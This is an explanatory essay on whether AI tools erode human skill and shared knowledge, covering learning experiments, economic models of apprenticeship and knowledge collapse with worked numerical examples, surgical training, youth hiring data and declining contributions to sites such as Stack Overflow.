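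Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved in this way. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months with the tool. Extra time in the job therefore doesn't easily explain the gain, but keen employees may be more willing to try suggestions and quicker to learn.

The outage results are rough. They cover only the length of each chat, not whether the agent solved the problem or satisfied the customer. The estimated time saving was also larger during outages (15 to 25 per cent) than when the tool was working (10 to 15 per cent). Losing a useful tool should not make people faster, so the chats during outages probably differed from the others in some way.

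### Why the results differ

The two studies differ most on what happens when people follow the AI's advice. Agents who adopted its suggestions learned the most, while programmers who had it write all their code learned little. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, hypothesizes that feedback explains the difference. An agent who sends a suggested reply soon sees how the customer reacts, then handles another customer, whereas a student who copies a solution may skip the practice the exercise was meant to provide. Tsipursky acknowledges that neither study tested this explanation.

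The chess experiment suggests that feedback isn't enough. Chess players also find out whether a move worked, but those who could have the best move revealed learned less than half as much. What learners do before seeing the answer may matter just as much. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 online chess players who sought AI feedback on their decisions. Feedback on failures improved their later play, but feedback on successes, which they were far more likely to seek, made it worse.

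What people learn from AI also depends on whether they can reuse its answers. A support agent who copies a good opening question can use it again with the next customer, so the suggestion is part of the skill. The answer to one maths problem doesn't help with the next one, so a student still has to learn the method.

Results also depend on what the AI replaces. Before they had the tool, support agents had a short weekly coaching session, in which managers often told them to work faster without explaining how. Even a little specific advice could improve on that. The Turkish students already had a teacher, textbooks and well-designed exercises, so the chatbot replaced practice that was working.

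A trainee lawyer who reviews AI drafts may be worse placed than either group. The trainee sees the AI's draft before trying to write one, and a missing clause may go unnoticed for years. A firm could address both problems by asking trainees to write their own draft first and having someone compare it with the AI's.

### Studies that follow learners for longer

The quiz in Anthropic's trial came minutes after the task, so the gap might have closed within days. Dolan (2026) reports an experiment in which students who studied new material with AI remembered less of it weeks later. For longer periods, researchers have had to rely on records of people who chose for themselves whether to use AI.

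*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that uses 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance exams. This resembles the Turkish pattern, but over a much longer period. However, students who adopt AI may differ from those who don't. For example, they may already be losing interest in school.

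*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses data from an online maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release to compare problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot with those that are not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, summarises the result from 3.2 million interactions. Study time fell sharply on the problems that AI could easily answer, and students did worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered. A general decline in effort would have affected the other problems too, so AI is a likely cause. One of the researchers told FutureEd's *From the Field* that the same might be happening in writing and science, but the data cover only maths.

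The effect may differ for the most committed learners. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for a pattern in their practice records that may indicate reliance on AI. A stronger pattern went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who also took part in the leading student contests, which ban AI. Some who began in the AI era and reached the main university contest did better without AI as the pattern in their practice grew stronger. The paper attributes this to the qualifying contests, which admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a replacement. A test without AI can therefore identify people who have learned the skill, but it doesn't help those who haven't.

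### What a quiz can show about tacit skill

Anthropic's participants spent about half an hour with Trio, a programming library, whereas skilled trades take years to learn. A programmer who did badly on the quiz might pick up the same knowledge in a week of using Trio at work. Anthropic says its trial doesn't settle whether an immediate quiz result predicts long-term skill.

The tests also mostly covered knowledge that someone had already put into words, such as what a particular Trio command does or how to find the slope of a line. Questions like these don't show whether a person has begun to develop a feel for when code or a contract seems wrong. The questions on finding errors come closest, and the AI group's disadvantage was largest there, but people answering them already know there is something to find.

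Short tests could therefore exaggerate the harm if learners soon catch up on facts they missed, or understate it if tacit skill depends on a long history of wrong guesses and corrections. A tool that prevents most errors would remove a little of that history every day. Rinta-Kahila, who led the study of the accountants, told Lenharo that future programmers, accountants and lawyers may not understand the foundations of their work well if they lack hands-on experience. No experiment has followed trainees for the years it would take to check that prediction.

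The customer-service study comes closest to testing tacit skill, and its result is encouraging. Good agents know when to show sympathy, when to stop and recap, and what to ask first, and their managers had trouble teaching this. The study also measured people's performance at work rather than on a quiz. But agents without the tool reached a similar level within months, so the skill is much quicker to acquire than a lawyer's or a surgeon's. The researchers also didn't test whether agents who had learned from the suggestions could recognise a bad one. A trainee lawyer might likewise pick up good phrasing from AI drafts within months, but still not have seen enough deals go wrong to notice a missing clause.

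## Will there still be junior jobs in which tacit knowledge is passed on?

A trainee lawyer who wants to compare their draft with the AI's needs a firm to employ them and a senior lawyer with time to go through both. Firms have traditionally had a commercial reason to provide this, because clients paid for trainees' routine work. If AI takes over that work, firms may lose this reason.

### How juniors pay for their training

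A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts, according to the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* (2025). The economist Gary Becker recognized that a firm that pays to teach someone a generally useful skill may lose them to a rival, which then gets the skill without paying for it. But if juniors earn money for the firm while they learn, as these lawyers do, it can recover the cost of training them before they leave.

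Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, explains why tacit knowledge makes it difficult for juniors to pay for training with borrowed money. Nobody can write down exactly what the senior is supposed to teach, so neither side could prove in court whether the teaching took place. A bank also can't repossess a skill if the borrower stops paying. Juniors therefore work in exchange for training, often accepting very long hours for their salary. Ide cites junior investment bankers who work 100 to 110 hours a week, and notes that the consultancy McKinsey accepts only 0.6 per cent of applicants. Prestige explains some of this competition, but Ide thinks the chance to learn from leading practitioners is also important.

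Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) quotes the law professor Nik Guggenberger, who says junior work has always served both billing and training, and that automating it leaves juniors with no real material to train on. Garicano's "supervision threshold" is the level of skill a person needs to supervise AI. Lawyers below it compete with the AI and can't check it, whereas a lawyer above it can recognise that an unusual business structure needs its own contract language. As AI improves, the threshold rises, so trainees have more to learn before they are useful and less paid work to do while they learn.

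Some junior work probably teaches very little, as Scott observed of older apprenticeships. In an extension of Ide's model, automating tasks with no learning value does not harm training. But it may be hard to tell which tasks those are. Reading a hundred ordinary supply contracts is dull, but it may teach a lawyer to notice when one contains less than it should.

### Ide's model: the same number of jobs, but weaker teachers

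Automation can damage training even if every junior still finds a job, because it can change whom they learn from. In Ide's model, people spend one period as juniors and the next as experts, and each junior becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for.

Suppose there are as many juniors as experts, and each expert who takes on work needs two juniors. Then only half of the experts can find juniors, and competition ensures that these are the more skilled half. They train the entire next generation, so average skill rises.

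Now suppose AI does a quarter of the junior work, so each expert needs only 1.5 juniors. Two thirds of the experts can now find juniors. Nobody is unemployed, but a quarter of the juniors are learning from experts who previously could not have attracted any. These juniors become weaker experts and have less to pass on.

In the long run, output in the model grows by a factor of n^θ each generation. Here n is the number of juniors per working expert, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. If θ is 0.5, reducing n from 2 to 1.5 cuts growth per generation from 41 to 22 per cent.

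Output still rises at first. Machines do the automated tasks better than juniors did, and the juniors whom the best experts no longer need allow others to take on work. With Ide's illustrative values, output immediately rises by about 68 per cent, but three generations later it is slightly lower than it would have been without the automation.

The best experts would keep more junior positions if juniors could pay what the training was worth to them. But juniors have no savings and can't accept a wage below zero, so these experts ignore part of the value of the positions they cut. In the model, the total loss can exceed the total gain if people care enough about future incomes.

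### How much growth might be lost?

In a 2025 version of the paper, Ide estimated the loss of annual growth, in percentage points, with this formula:

100(1+g)[1 − (1 − a x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

- **g** is the annual growth rate without the automation.
- **a** is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over.
- **x**, between 0 and 1, scales how much the loss of those tasks reduces the passing on of skill. If x is 0, automation costs no growth.
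- **θ** measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest, as before.
- **T** is the length of a generation in years.

The formula works like the example of the two juniors. The amount of skill passed on shrinks by the proportion a x^(1/θ). Raising the remaining fraction to the power θ gives the effect on growth over a generation, and dividing the exponent θ by T converts this to an annual effect.

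Ide sets g at 2 per cent, x at 0.65, θ at 0.5 and T at 20 years, so x^(1/θ) is 0.65 squared, or 0.4225. If AI takes over 5 per cent of entry-level tasks, the amount of skill passed on falls by 0.05 × 0.4225, or about 2.1 per cent, which leaves about 0.979 of the original amount. Raising 0.979 to the power 0.025 gives about 0.99947, and the formula then gives a loss of about 0.05 percentage points a year. If AI takes over 30 per cent, the amount of skill passed on falls by about 12.7 per cent and the annual loss is about 0.35 points.

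A loss of 0.35 percentage points lowers growth from 2 to about 1.65 per cent a year. After 40 years, output would be nearly 13 per cent lower than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. This figure excludes the initial gain from automation.

The result depends heavily on x, which is hard to measure. In the 30 per cent case, the loss would be 0.07 points if x were 0.3, but 0.91 points if x were 1. The estimate also leaves out innovation driven by AI, new kinds of junior work, and what juniors learn from one another, all of which could make the loss smaller.

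The 2026 version considers whether technology could create new junior work. Spreadsheets, for example, took over arithmetic that clerks used to do, but also created work for junior analysts, who had to standardise data and check complicated formulas. In the model, growth speeds up if a technology leads the best experts to hire more juniors.

AI might also let an expert take on more projects, and so employ more juniors even if each project needs fewer. A partner who needs 1.5 juniors per deal instead of two, but can handle three deals instead of two, would employ 4.5 juniors instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of junior positions better than this kind of expansion. AI could also teach juniors directly, a possibility Ide leaves for future work and on which the learning experiments gave mixed results.

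### AI may also make a trained expert worth more

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) argues that firms might keep training juniors because AI, although it can do much of a beginner's work, can also make a fully trained person more productive. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo calls these effects a rising floor and a rising ceiling. As the floor rises, "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing", but a rising ceiling gives juniors more to learn and makes advanced juniors worth more to the firm.

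In an early version of the paper, Garicano and Rayo compare the value of a trained expert who uses AI with the value of what AI produces on its own. They find that if the first is more than e (about 2.72) times the second, apprenticeship is guaranteed to stay viable, meaning at least as profitable as before AI. The revised version compares the trained expert with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, which is nearly the same comparison.

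A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. A firm teaches a junior gradually, because a junior who learned everything at once could then leave. Suppose the junior earns nothing until training ends after T years, and discounts future income at a rate r. To keep the junior from leaving, the firm can let their productivity start at e^(−rT) times an expert's and grow at the rate r. Longer training gives the firm more years of unpaid work, but the junior has to start at a lower level. The value of that work to the firm is proportional to T × e^(−rT), which is greatest when T is 1/r. The junior then starts with 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of an expert's productivity.

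If AI produces less than 37 per cent of what an expert does, it replaces only work below the level where the junior would start anyway, so the bargain survives. If it produces more, the firm has to start the junior at a higher level, which leaves less to teach.

For example, with a discount rate of 10 per cent, training lasts ten years. If AI produces 50 units of work and an expert produces 100, the ratio of expert to AI output is 2, and training shrinks to about seven years. The firm then gets fewer years of cheap work from a trainee and may decide not to hire one. But if AI also raises the expert's output to 150, the ratio is 3 and the ten-year training is viable again.

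This is a serious argument against assuming that automation must end apprenticeship. But the ratio can fall as well as rise, and if it falls below e, training may continue but is no longer guaranteed. The simplified version also assumes that the firm can hand over the first 37 per cent of an expert's skill at once. A firm can give juniors a manual on their first day but not a feel for contracts, which they used to develop by doing the work that AI now does. Rayo suggests that universities could bring students up to the higher starting level, mainly by teaching broad principles. That may work better for the parts of a skill that people can put into words.

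*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers learn by doing tasks and later become managers, who use their skill to create new tasks. Cheaper AI has opposite effects in this model depending on how much workers learn. If they learn a lot, it helps skilled managers create more tasks, and the next workers learn even more. If they learn little, it mostly replaces them, and learning can fall to zero. Individual firms have little reason to prevent this, because one firm's choices hardly affect how many skilled managers the whole industry will have. Afrouzi and colleagues therefore propose taxing the profits from automation and subsidising the creation of new tasks, whereas a general tax on AI would discourage new tasks as well as automation.

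### Surgical trainees who kept their jobs but lost practice

Robotic surgery is an earlier case of a new tool reducing training without abolishing the trainees' jobs. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane spent two years comparing robotic with traditional surgery at five sites and interviewed people about surgical training at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. Trainees in traditional open surgery learned well by gradually taking on more of each operation, but they had a much smaller role in robotic surgery.

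Open surgery often requires several pairs of hands, so a senior surgeon has a reason to involve a trainee. With a robot, one surgeon can control the instruments from a console. Beane reports in a Robohub account of the fieldwork that trainees at the sites generally got ten to twenty times less time operating. Senior surgeons, who were responsible for the patient's safety, were reluctant to give a beginner the controls for long.

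The robot's manufacturer, Intuitive, introduced a second console so that a senior surgeon could hand control to a trainee and take it back, but trainees at Beane's sites did not get noticeably more operating time and mostly watched on a screen. As a chief of urology told Beane, "Watching movies does not make you an actor." The obstacle was evidently more than technical, since the second console let senior surgeons share the work but gave them no new reason to do so.

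Beane told UC Santa Barbara that many trainees finished with a licence to use the robot but without crucial surgical skills. Some became competent by finding practice outside the approved route, which is the "shadow learning" of the paper's title. This fieldwork is strong evidence of how trainees lost practice, but it doesn't show how many patients received worse care as a result.

Hospitals can deliberately restore some of the practice. CU Anschutz describes a class in which trainees who had already assisted at the bedside used the console in a low-stakes setting. One trainee said it showed them where they might struggle, such as with suturing. Hospitals must set aside time for this kind of practice, whereas trainees in open surgery used to practise while doing work the hospital needed anyway.

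The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a surgical robot doesn't decide where to cut. But an AI drafting tool could have a similar effect in a law firm. A partner who used to need a junior to write the first draft can now do the whole job alone, and the junior may be left to watch.

### Are firms hiring fewer young people?

Young people in jobs exposed to AI have fared worse than others in some countries, but studies disagree about how much of this is due to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations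 since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

Canada's national statistics office found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

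The earlier studies that Ide reviews also have mixed results. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms, while senior employment was unaffected. In Brazil, AI seems to have displaced young workers in administrative jobs but helped those in production. A Danish study found that many workers had adopted chatbots and reorganised their tasks, with little measurable effect on earnings.

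The French result may matter more for training than the steady headcount suggests, because a firm can keep the same number of staff for years while recruiting fewer beginners, as long as its experienced people stay. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed, and may not last once they retire.

### What hiring figures miss about training

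Employment figures don't show what people learn in their jobs. Any survey would have counted Beane's trainees as employed surgeons in training, whatever they were learning. In Ide's model, too, growth can fall while the number of junior jobs stays the same. The Canadian finding is therefore good news about jobs but only weak evidence that training hasn't suffered.

Learning could also fall by less than hiring does. A firm that hires six trainees instead of ten might give each of them more of a senior lawyer's attention, although the four people not hired would still have to learn somewhere else. In an extension of Ide's model, teaching fewer juniors can make the teaching more effective.

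There is some evidence that juniors' colleagues and first employers affect their later careers. Ide cites a study that used office closures and later return-to-office rules at a large US company to compare engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who did not. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Another study found that economists who finished their doctorates when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. In Spain, young workers whose first job was at a larger firm later earned more, and skill development seems to explain part of the difference.

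These studies support Ide's assumption that early placements have lasting effects, but none of them concerns AI, so they don't show that AI is moving juniors away from the best teachers. Ide's only evidence for that claim is press reports that graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. These reports don't show that the graduates are learning from worse teachers, because a small firm may give a beginner more varied work and more time with a partner than a famous firm would.

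Researchers would need to follow juniors from one employer to the next and record whom they work with and what they do. Law firms already have some of this information, because lawyers log their hours by client and task. A firm could use those records to check whether its 2026 trainees spend less time than its 2022 trainees did on drafting and on deals that its best partners also work on.

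## Can a society's shared knowledge shrink while each decision improves?

A lawyer who works out why a contract is missing a clause helps the client, but the lesson may also reach other lawyers through a colleague, a seminar or a published model contract. Nobody pays the lawyer for helping those other lawyers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which AI removes the reason to do the work that produces such shared lessons. In the model, everyone who takes the AI's advice makes better decisions at first, while the knowledge they all share slowly shrinks.

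### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

In this model, general knowledge is what everyone in a community can draw on, such as an understanding of diseases and their treatment. Context-specific knowledge is what a person needs to know about their own case, such as one patient's symptoms. The model assumes that context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, because a doctor who has recorded every symptom still can't treat a disease that nobody understands.

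People learn about their own case because they benefit from it, and this adds a little to general knowledge. For example, a software engineer tracks down a rare bug to get a working system. If she then explains the fix on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, the explanation mostly benefits strangers. Each contribution is so small that people ignore it when they decide how hard to work.

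In the basic model, AI only gives advice about individual cases. The better the advice, the less a person gains from investigating the case themselves, so they put in less effort and add less to general knowledge. Meanwhile, existing knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and financial products appear.

### The equations

Each person estimates two things, the general state of the world and the facts of their own case. An estimate counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. Its precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a higher precision means a more accurate estimate. The chance that an estimate with precision p is right is

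G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A precision of 1 gives a 68 per cent chance of being right, and a precision of 4 gives 95 per cent.

A person's expected payoff, leaving out a constant, is

ΔG·G(X) + ΔX·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

- **X** is the precision of general knowledge.
- **Y** is the precision of context-specific knowledge. It equals 1/σ² + λI·e + τA, which adds together what the person knows at the start, what they learn through effort, and what the AI tells them.
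- **e** is effort, and **α**, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply its cost rises.
- **ΔG** is the value of getting only the general estimate right, and **ΔX** is the extra value of getting both right. Each is a single symbol, and the two add up to 1.

People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains them:

e^(α−1) = ΔX·λI·G(X)·g(Y)

Here g(Y) is the slope of G, or how much a small increase in precision raises the chance of being right. This slope shrinks as Y grows. AI advice raises Y, which lowers the right-hand side, so people choose less effort. An increase in general knowledge raises G(X), so people choose more effort.

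General knowledge in the next period is

1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + λG·I·e)]

where I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λG is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. The AI's precision, τA, does not appear here. In the basic model AI affects general knowledge only by changing how much effort people make.

### A worked example

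Acemoglu and colleagues don't fit their model to data, so these values are only illustrative: α = 1.2, ΔX = 1, λI = 4, σ² = 1, Σ² = 0.05 and λG·I = 10.

Without AI, general knowledge settles at about 4.05 and effort at about 0.103. Effort adds 10 × 0.103 = 1.03 to general knowledge, raising it to 5.08, and the formula then brings it back to 1/(0.05 + 1/5.08) = 4.05. People get the general estimate right 95.6 per cent of the time and their own case right 76.5 per cent of the time, so they get both right about 73 per cent of the time.

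Now suppose people get an AI with a precision of 1, which makes its advice as informative as what they know about their case before making any effort.

| Periods since AI arrived | General knowledge (X) | Effort (e) | Chance of getting both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4.05 | 0.103 | 73.1% |
| 0 | 4.05 | 0.0086 | 80.9% |
| 1 | 3.43 | 0.0079 | 79.2% |
| 5 | 2.18 | 0.0054 | 72.7% |
| 10 | 1.55 | 0.0035 | 66.4% |
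| 20 | 1.01 | 0.0018 | 57.9% |

Effort falls at once to about a twelfth of its old level, but people still know more about their own cases than before. However, they add only 0.09 to general knowledge each period instead of 1.03, which is too little to keep up with a changing world. After five periods, their decisions are slightly worse than without AI. Because they also save effort, their overall payoff stays above its old level until the ninth period. Each period brings a new group of people, and the model does not specify how long a period lasts, so five periods could mean five years or much longer.

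People in the example have good reason to use AI, because giving it up after 20 periods would immediately lower their chance of getting both estimates right from 58 to about 50 per cent. Their effort would also jump to about 0.05, and general knowledge would begin to recover. The model therefore contains no deskilling. People stop learning because it is no longer worth the effort, and they can start again at full strength whenever it is. If they also lost the ability to learn from a case, as the accountants seem to have done when their software did the work, recovery would be slower than the model implies.

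### When a decline becomes a trap

Whether general knowledge, X, can disappear altogether depends on α. When X is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X^(1/(2(α−1))). With α at 1.2, that exponent is 2.5. If X falls to a quarter of its level, the effort needed falls to a sixteenth, but the effort people make falls to a thirty-second, so general knowledge keeps falling.

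The chosen effort shrinks faster than the required effort whenever α − 1 is below 1/4. Zero knowledge is then a stable state, and a community whose knowledge falls below a tipping point moves towards zero. In the example, the tipping point without AI is only about 0.0003, so the danger is remote. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and once the AI's precision passes roughly 0.73, no positive level of general knowledge can sustain itself. Just below that precision, people still get both estimates right about 44 per cent of the time in the long run, but just above it the chance eventually falls to zero, however much the community knew at the start.

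The condition on α is strict. If the reward for effort fell by 1 per cent, people would have to cut their effort by more than 4 per cent, before allowing for the slightly higher return on effort when people do less of it. If α is 1.5 instead, a society can lose shared knowledge and still make better decisions permanently. The same AI cuts effort by a little more than half and general knowledge falls from about 5.5 to 3.8, but the chance of getting both estimates right rises from 81 to 83 per cent and stays there.

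Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call this responsiveness of effort the model's "unmeasured linchpin". They expect it to vary between occupations, since licensing, liability and reputation give doctors and lawyers extra reasons to keep learning. This variation is a fair objection to forecasts of general collapse. But they go too far in suggesting that the best level of AI accuracy is at or near the technical limit if effort responds weakly. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even without a trap, making AI more accurate eventually lowers long-run welfare, which approaches zero as accuracy grows without limit.

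That proof uses a basic model in which the AI's precision stays fixed while human knowledge decays, although Acemoglu and colleagues recognise that AI systems learn from what people discover. If the AI's advice got worse as human knowledge declined, people would have more reason to investigate for themselves. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models a similar loop in which AI displaces workers, then becomes less productive as the quality of its data falls, so some of the work returns to people.

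### AI that adds to general knowledge

The basic model's assumption that AI discovers nothing general is hard to defend. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are available to biologists everywhere. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026).

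Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model so that AI adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each period. General knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, though it may settle at a low level. In the worked example, if AI added 0.1 a period, general knowledge would settle near 1.6 and people would get both estimates right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent before AI. Matching the earlier rate would take about 0.23 a period, less than a quarter of what people used to contribute. AI could therefore leave people better off without replacing all of the lost human learning.

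AI probably contributes more new knowledge in some fields than in others. Acemoglu and colleagues expect real discoveries where a machine can check the answer, as in games, searches for better algorithms and formal proofs. Where checking is slow, they think AI output is more likely to recycle its training data. Checking is slow in much of contract law. In their model, a discovery helps only if people can use it, which is uncertain for a proof that few people understand.

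AI might also help people share what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi suggest it could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that each hour of effort teaches more people. In the example, sharing would have to become about five times as effective for decisions to stay as good as they were before AI. Acemoglu and colleagues also model an AI that pools knowledge better as its advice becomes more accurate. With α at 1.2, general knowledge still vanishes at very high accuracy unless each extra unit of precision multiplies the effectiveness of pooling by about twelve.

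This part of the model fits written knowledge better than tacit knowledge. In the model, everyone in the community can draw on the whole shared stock at once, whereas a feel for contracts passes slowly between people who work together. One could represent tacit knowledge by shrinking the community, perhaps to a single firm or hospital department. The danger would then be greater, because in the model a smaller community's knowledge collapses at a lower level of AI accuracy. But the model leaves out a possible motive to keep learning, which is that a small group may notice when one of its members stops contributing.

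### People who would go on learning anyway

The people in the model are all alike and stay for one period, so there are no experienced experts whose job is to maintain a profession's knowledge. Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that this omission produces the trap. Robbins draws on work by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues on grandmothers, who had decades of experience and helped keep younger relatives alive. In every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age. Senior practitioners play a similar role in a profession. They teach, write standards and correct others for reasons that AI advice doesn't remove, so they keep adding to general knowledge when beginners stop.

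Robbins is right that even a few such people would remove the stable state at zero. Their contribution is mathematically the same as that of an AI that makes discoveries, so a small contribution isn't enough. In the worked example, decisions still end up worse than before AI if senior experts add 0.1 a period. Robbins also takes the supply of experts for granted. Grandmothers gain their expertise by growing older, but senior lawyers need years of practice, and in Ide's model automating junior work can leave the next generation with weaker teachers.

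Robbins wants organisations to create posts for experienced practitioners who would regularly check AI output in their field and have the authority to turn the failures they find into new standards and training material. Producing general knowledge would then be part of someone's paid job instead of a by-product of other work.

A blog essay, *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, objects that people also learn out of curiosity, vanity, competition and love of a craft. It offers no measurements, but the example shows how strong these motives would have to be. If they kept effort at 0.05, about half its old level, people would eventually get both estimates right 79 per cent of the time, which is better than before AI. About a quarter of the old effort would be enough to match the pre-AI rate. The pessimistic result therefore depends on a very deep cut in effort, like the fall to a twelfth in the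 example.

The learning experiments are only loosely relevant here because they measured what learners gained themselves, while the model depends on what those learners would have passed on to others. Some chess players and students in the experiments relied heavily on AI even when they were supposed to be learning, so interest in a subject does not always keep people making an effort.

People might also respond when AI answers fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population more successful, because copiers rely on others to keep up with a changing world. The paradox remained when an AI to copy from was added, but disappeared when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. This remedy works only where people notice the failure. The paper also summarises a model by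 Baumann et al. in which, as in the work of Acemoglu and colleagues, AI use can leave people worse off than they were before AI.

### Making AI advice worse on purpose

Because very accurate advice discourages learning, Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who adds random error to it. Under the best policy they find, the regulator suppresses AI advice completely until general knowledge recovers, then allows it permanently with a cap on its accuracy. If general knowledge is still high when the policy starts, the regulator can skip the suppression phase.

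In the worked example, the best cap limits the AI's precision to about 0.28, down from 1. People's long-run payoff is then about 0.693, compared with 0.677 without AI, while with unrestricted AI it falls towards zero. The gain over having no AI comes entirely from saved effort, because people get both estimates right about 72 per cent of the time, slightly less often than without AI.

In medicine, this policy would give today's patients worse advice for the sake of future ones. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that it could work in practice. A developer that weakened its own product would lose customers to one that didn't, accuracy is hard to define in law, and governments could not easily check whether other countries complied. They see more hope in rules for particular professions, some of which already restrict how their members give advice. A regulator would also need to know how strongly people's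 effort responds to AI, since a cap that makes sense when α is 1.2 could do harm when α is 1.5.

The model also supports a less painful policy: pooling human knowledge more effectively, which always raises welfare, however accurate AI is. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from Acemoglu's research centre, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. The benefit has limits, though. In a very large community with α at 1.2, making the pool ten times bigger raises the AI accuracy at which knowledge collapses by only about 0.9 units of precision.

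In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Thiemo Fetzer (2026) argues that the danger is greater than the model implies, because companies can sell predictions about individuals but earn little from checking and sharing what is generally true. Fetzer wants universities, public agencies and other bodies to take on that work. The claim about incentives is plausible for advertising and finance, though Fetzer doesn't estimate how large the effect is. Kallel and El Louadi also favour public institutions of this kind, since a country can build them without an international agreement or cooperation from AI developers.

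### Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and decomp.dev

The clearest evidence that people share less comes from Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi report a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared the site with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted, so a general loss of interest in such forums is an unlikely explanation. Activity has continued to fall since. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less in areas that ChatGPT covers well.

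These findings match one step of the model, in which people who get a private answer stop contributing to a public one. They don't show that programmers know less. Questions that people would once have posted may now be in private chats or a company's internal notes, where outsiders can't count them. AI developers may also train models on some of those chats, which would preserve the knowledge but let the public reach it only through the model. And some of the missing questions may already have had good answers on the site, so losing them did little harm.

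The model's other steps have less support. Kallel and El Louadi add a prediction that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped sharing. Programming may be a poor test of this. AI programming tools have improved greatly while Stack Overflow has declined, but a computer can score programming tasks, so the tools may not need new answers from people. A better test would look at a field with no such scoring. It would need to count how many contributors leave altogether as well as how much the remaining ones write, because Kallel and El Louadi expect most of the damage to come from people who leave.

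Volunteers used to spend years reconstructing the source code of old video games from the finished programs, and decomp.dev was one of the sites that served them. By October 2026 hobbyists were doing this work with AI, and on 15 October the site announced that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work (404 Media, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...*, October 2026). Hobbyists were still producing reconstructions, however. The task suits AI because a computer can compare the rebuilt game with the original (TechSpot, *Decompilation on Steroids*, October 2026).

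Anyone who studies the rebuilt code can still learn how a game works. But a newcomer may no longer find a community of people who have reconstructed games by hand and can explain how they knew where to look. The basic model can't represent this outcome, because its single number for general knowledge would have to go up for the new code and down for the lost community at the same time.

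## Does relying on the same few models make experts think alike?

Lawyers who use the same AI model could become more alike in three ways. They might write in similar words, which does little harm in contracts, where standard phrases are easier to interpret. They might have similar ideas, such as how to divide a risk between buyer and supplier. The third way, and the only one that directly weakens oversight, is that they might make similar errors, so that when one lawyer overlooks a missing clause, the others do too.

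### What five opinions are worth

Suppose five experts each judge whether a contract is sound. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Exactly three are right about 20 per cent of the time, exactly four 41 per cent, and all five 33 per cent, so the majority is right 94 per cent of the time.

Now suppose all five adopt the answer of an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time. Each expert is right more often, but the group is right only 85 per cent of the time, because five copies of one answer are no more reliable than one. The AI would have to be right more than 94 per cent of the time for the group to gain by copying it.

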